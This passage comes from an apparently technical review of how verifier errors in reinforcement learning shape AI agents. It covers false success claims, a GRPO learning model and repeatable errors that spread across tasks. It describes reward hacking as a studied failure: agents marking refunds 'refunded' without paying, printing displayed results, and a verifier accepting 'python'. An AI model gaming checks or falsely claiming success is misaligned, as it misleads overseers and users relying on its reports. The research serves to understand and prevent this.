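None of these four studies shows that agents take fewer shortcuts. They mainly count completed tasks, and an agent can complete more tasks by retrying more sensibly. Dong and colleagues come closest, because their test gives no credit to a run that a fault has thrown off course, even if the final answer happens to be right. Such runs made up 56.1% of the total for the untrained model and 28.5% for the trained one, but an agent can go off course without taking a shortcut.

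In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) counted false claims of success. They trained models to imitate more than 50,000 example runs, many of which contained tool failures and recoveries written by GPT-5. This is supervised learning, so there is no reward to exploit. When the finished agent meets an error, it also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the advice for that failure. The table gives the number of false claims of success per 100 tool failures.

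| Model | No extra training | Trained on successful runs only | PALADIN without stored failures | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 71 | 32 | 35 | 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 43 | 32 | 31 | 5 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 40 | 19 | 27 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 35 | 43 | 19 |

Full PALADIN made far fewer false claims. But without the stored failures, three of the four models made more false claims than models trained only on successful runs, and the fourth made about as many. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the stored advice than from practice with failures. GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the runs, so the counts depend on its accuracy.

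There is little reason to expect random faults to remove most shortcuts. Moving the coin in CoinRun worked because it broke the link between running right and earning the reward. A random timeout doesn't break the link between refunding the top row of the list and earning the reward, since the agent can try again and refund the same row. But after a false confirmation, an agent that trusts the success message would lose its reward, provided the verifier checks the payment.

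A direct test would train one agent with faults and one without, then give both impossible tasks or a planted folder of solutions.

### When reward errors slow learning and when they reverse it

The verifier can make mistakes even when all the tools work. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues model whether such mistakes change only how fast an agent learns or also what it eventually learns.

They start with a single task on which every attempt is either correct or wrong. Let *p* be the share of wrong attempts. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, *σ*. On average, a correct attempt scores higher than a wrong one by *J*/*σ*, where *J* is Youden's index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. With learning rate *η*, this leads to

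rate of change of *p* = −*η* × (*J*/*σ*) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

If *J* is positive, wrong attempts gradually disappear. If it is zero, learning stalls, and if it is negative, wrong attempts become more common until they dominate.

For the shop's improved verifier, *J* is 0.83, and it accepts 61.8% of runs when 40% of them are wrong. That makes *σ* = √(0.618 × 0.382) = 0.486. The share of wrong runs then changes at a rate of

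−*η* × (0.83/0.486) × 0.4² × 0.6² = −0.098*η*

The table compares this with three other verifiers at the same point in training.

| Correct runs accepted | Wrong runs accepted | *J* | Rate of change of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | −0.118*η* |
| 95% | 12% | 0.83 | −0.098*η* |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 70% | −0.10 | +0.012*η* |

The shop's verifier slows learning by about a sixth at this point, but the slowdown grows as the agent improves. By the same equation, cutting the share of wrong runs from 40% to 1% takes nearly twice as long as it would with a perfect verifier, and cutting it to 0.1% takes more than four times as long.

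Most of this delay comes from the 5% of correct runs that the verifier rejects. Once nearly every run is correct, these rejections cause most of the variation in reward and obscure the few real mistakes. A verifier that accepted every correct run and 17% of wrong ones would have the same *J* but would add only 10–16% to the training time.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificial errors in the reward. Accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. The model relies on several assumptions:

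- All wrong attempts at a task have the same chance of acceptance.
- The agent sometimes succeeds from the start, since training cannot reinforce a correct attempt that never occurs.
- Training follows the average over very many attempts, although a real group may contain only eight.
- Each task evolves separately, although a language model uses the same parameters for all of them.

Rad and colleagues allow the two acceptance rates to drift during training. If the rates drift, the equation gives only the direction of learning at that moment.

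The first assumption is the most troublesome. It fails for the verifier described earlier, which rejects 35 of an agent's 40 wrong runs but always accepts the other 5. If that verifier accepts 95% of correct runs, *J* is 0.825, and the equation implies that all the wrong runs will disappear. But those 5 receive the reward every time, slightly more often than correct runs do, so training favours them over correct work.

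### Random errors and repeatable errors

An agent can exploit a verifier's mistakes only if they are repeatable. If the shop's script accepts a random 12% of wrong refunds, a wrong refund earns an average reward of 0.12, and the agent can't pick one that will pass. A script that accepts every refund less than a dollar short and rejects all other wrong ones could have the same false-positive rate, but an agent that always underpays by 50 cents would earn full reward.

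Random errors often do little harm. Zhang, Plesner and colleagues (2026) flipped verdicts at random, drawing new flips for each pass through the training data, and saw little loss in performance with up to 15% of verdicts wrong. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) gives the tolerable level in that work as 20%. Either figure is consistent with *Rate or Fate*, since flipping 15% of verdicts still leaves *J* at 0.70 and 20% leaves it at 0.60.

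*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes more lasting damage. Its experiments added random errors to the reward while training models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Using more computing power for extra attempts per problem did not close the accuracy gap caused by the errors, and each increase helped less than the last. False negatives did more harm than false positives.

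This need not contradict Rate or Fate, which concerns longer training, because these experiments instead added more attempts at each step. The greater harm from false negatives also matches the long delay they cause in the equation. An agent that would eventually catch up can still be behind when the developer stops training.

A software test suite makes repeatable errors, because it accepts the same buggy program every time. Zhang nevertheless found a gap of only 0.20 points between models trained with weak and strong tests. Zhang's preregistered analysis counted gaps of up to 1.5 points as harmless, and the upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points. The result also stayed within the 1.5-point margin for two other model families. Training for twice as long did not increase the share of false positives.

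These errors were repeatable, but a bug that passes the tests for one exercise usually earns no reward on the next. In Zhang's largest category of false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, with no sign of a common trick. By contrast, Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted the word "python" on every problem, and accuracy collapsed.

### Errors that work on many tasks

Li and colleagues studied the effect of reuse directly, starting from a known result about training with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best policy under this penalty keeps the original odds between any two answers that earn the same reward. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time and rejected answers 60% of the time. If training eliminates the rejected answers, the other two keep their three-to-one ratio and rise to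 75% and 25%, so accuracy improves but a quarter of the rewarded answers are still wrong.

Real training can depart from this result because all tasks share the same parameters. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of each one exactly. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to every problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the false-positive rate.

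| | Share of rewarded answers that were wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, a different wrong answer for each problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, the same wrong answer for every problem | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Each problem affects the others through the shared parameters. Training on a problem whose verifier accepts a certain wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all problems, and training on one whose verifier rejects it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, it made almost no difference whether the problems shared the same wrong answer.

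In a simplified version of Li and colleagues' theory, a wrong answer spreads if the share of tasks that accept it is larger than the agent's current pass rate. A wrong answer that 30% of tasks accept would spread while the agent's pass rate is 20% and decline once the pass rate reaches 50%. Li and colleagues note that their own networks violate the simplifying assumptions, so this rule is only a rough guide.

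The 16.0% figure is also an average of ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%. The share of wrong answers fell from its starting level in five runs and rose in the other five. At a higher learning rate, it rose in all ten. More sharing led to more wrong answers at every learning rate where training converged, but whether their share ended above or below its starting level depended on the learning rate.

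Li and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may disagree because some errors work across many tasks and others do not. Several of the studies fit this explanation. Listing the labels works on every train puzzle, and printing the displayed result works on every *EnvLunch* task. Training spread both tricks when nothing penalised them. Zhang's buggy programs each worked on only one exercise, and they did not spread. In the shop, setting the status field to "refunded" without sending a payment works on every order, so training is likely to spread this error.

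Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors and found that accuracy after training differed by up to 38 points. They recommend first repairing errors on wrong answers that the untrained model already tends to give on many tasks.

Moya and colleagues analyse what makes accepted errors a growing share of accepted runs. Let *h*, *g* and *n* be the average directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make accepted errors, correct runs and rejected runs more likely. Let *q* be the share of accepted runs that are wrong. In their model, *q* grows if

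(*h* − *g*) · (*g* − *n*) + *q*‖*h* − *g*‖² > 0

The first term is positive if an update that moves the agent from rejected runs toward correct ones also makes accepted errors more likely relative to correct runs. This could happen if the agent learns to set the status field, which every correct refund includes, faster than it learns to send the payment. The second term grows with *q*, so errors can reinforce themselves. If the first term is −0.2 and ‖*h* − *g*‖² is 1, errors decline while they make up less than 20% of accepted runs and spread above that share.

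Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the verifier's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing correct runs, because the same record of verdicts could arise if the correct runs and the errors were swapped. They propose auditing some accepted responses and using the true labels to adjust training. This reversed the fall in correctness in a language model whose reward had been rising as its correctness fell. The shop could similarly check a sample of accepted refunds against its payment records and use the results to correct the agent's training.
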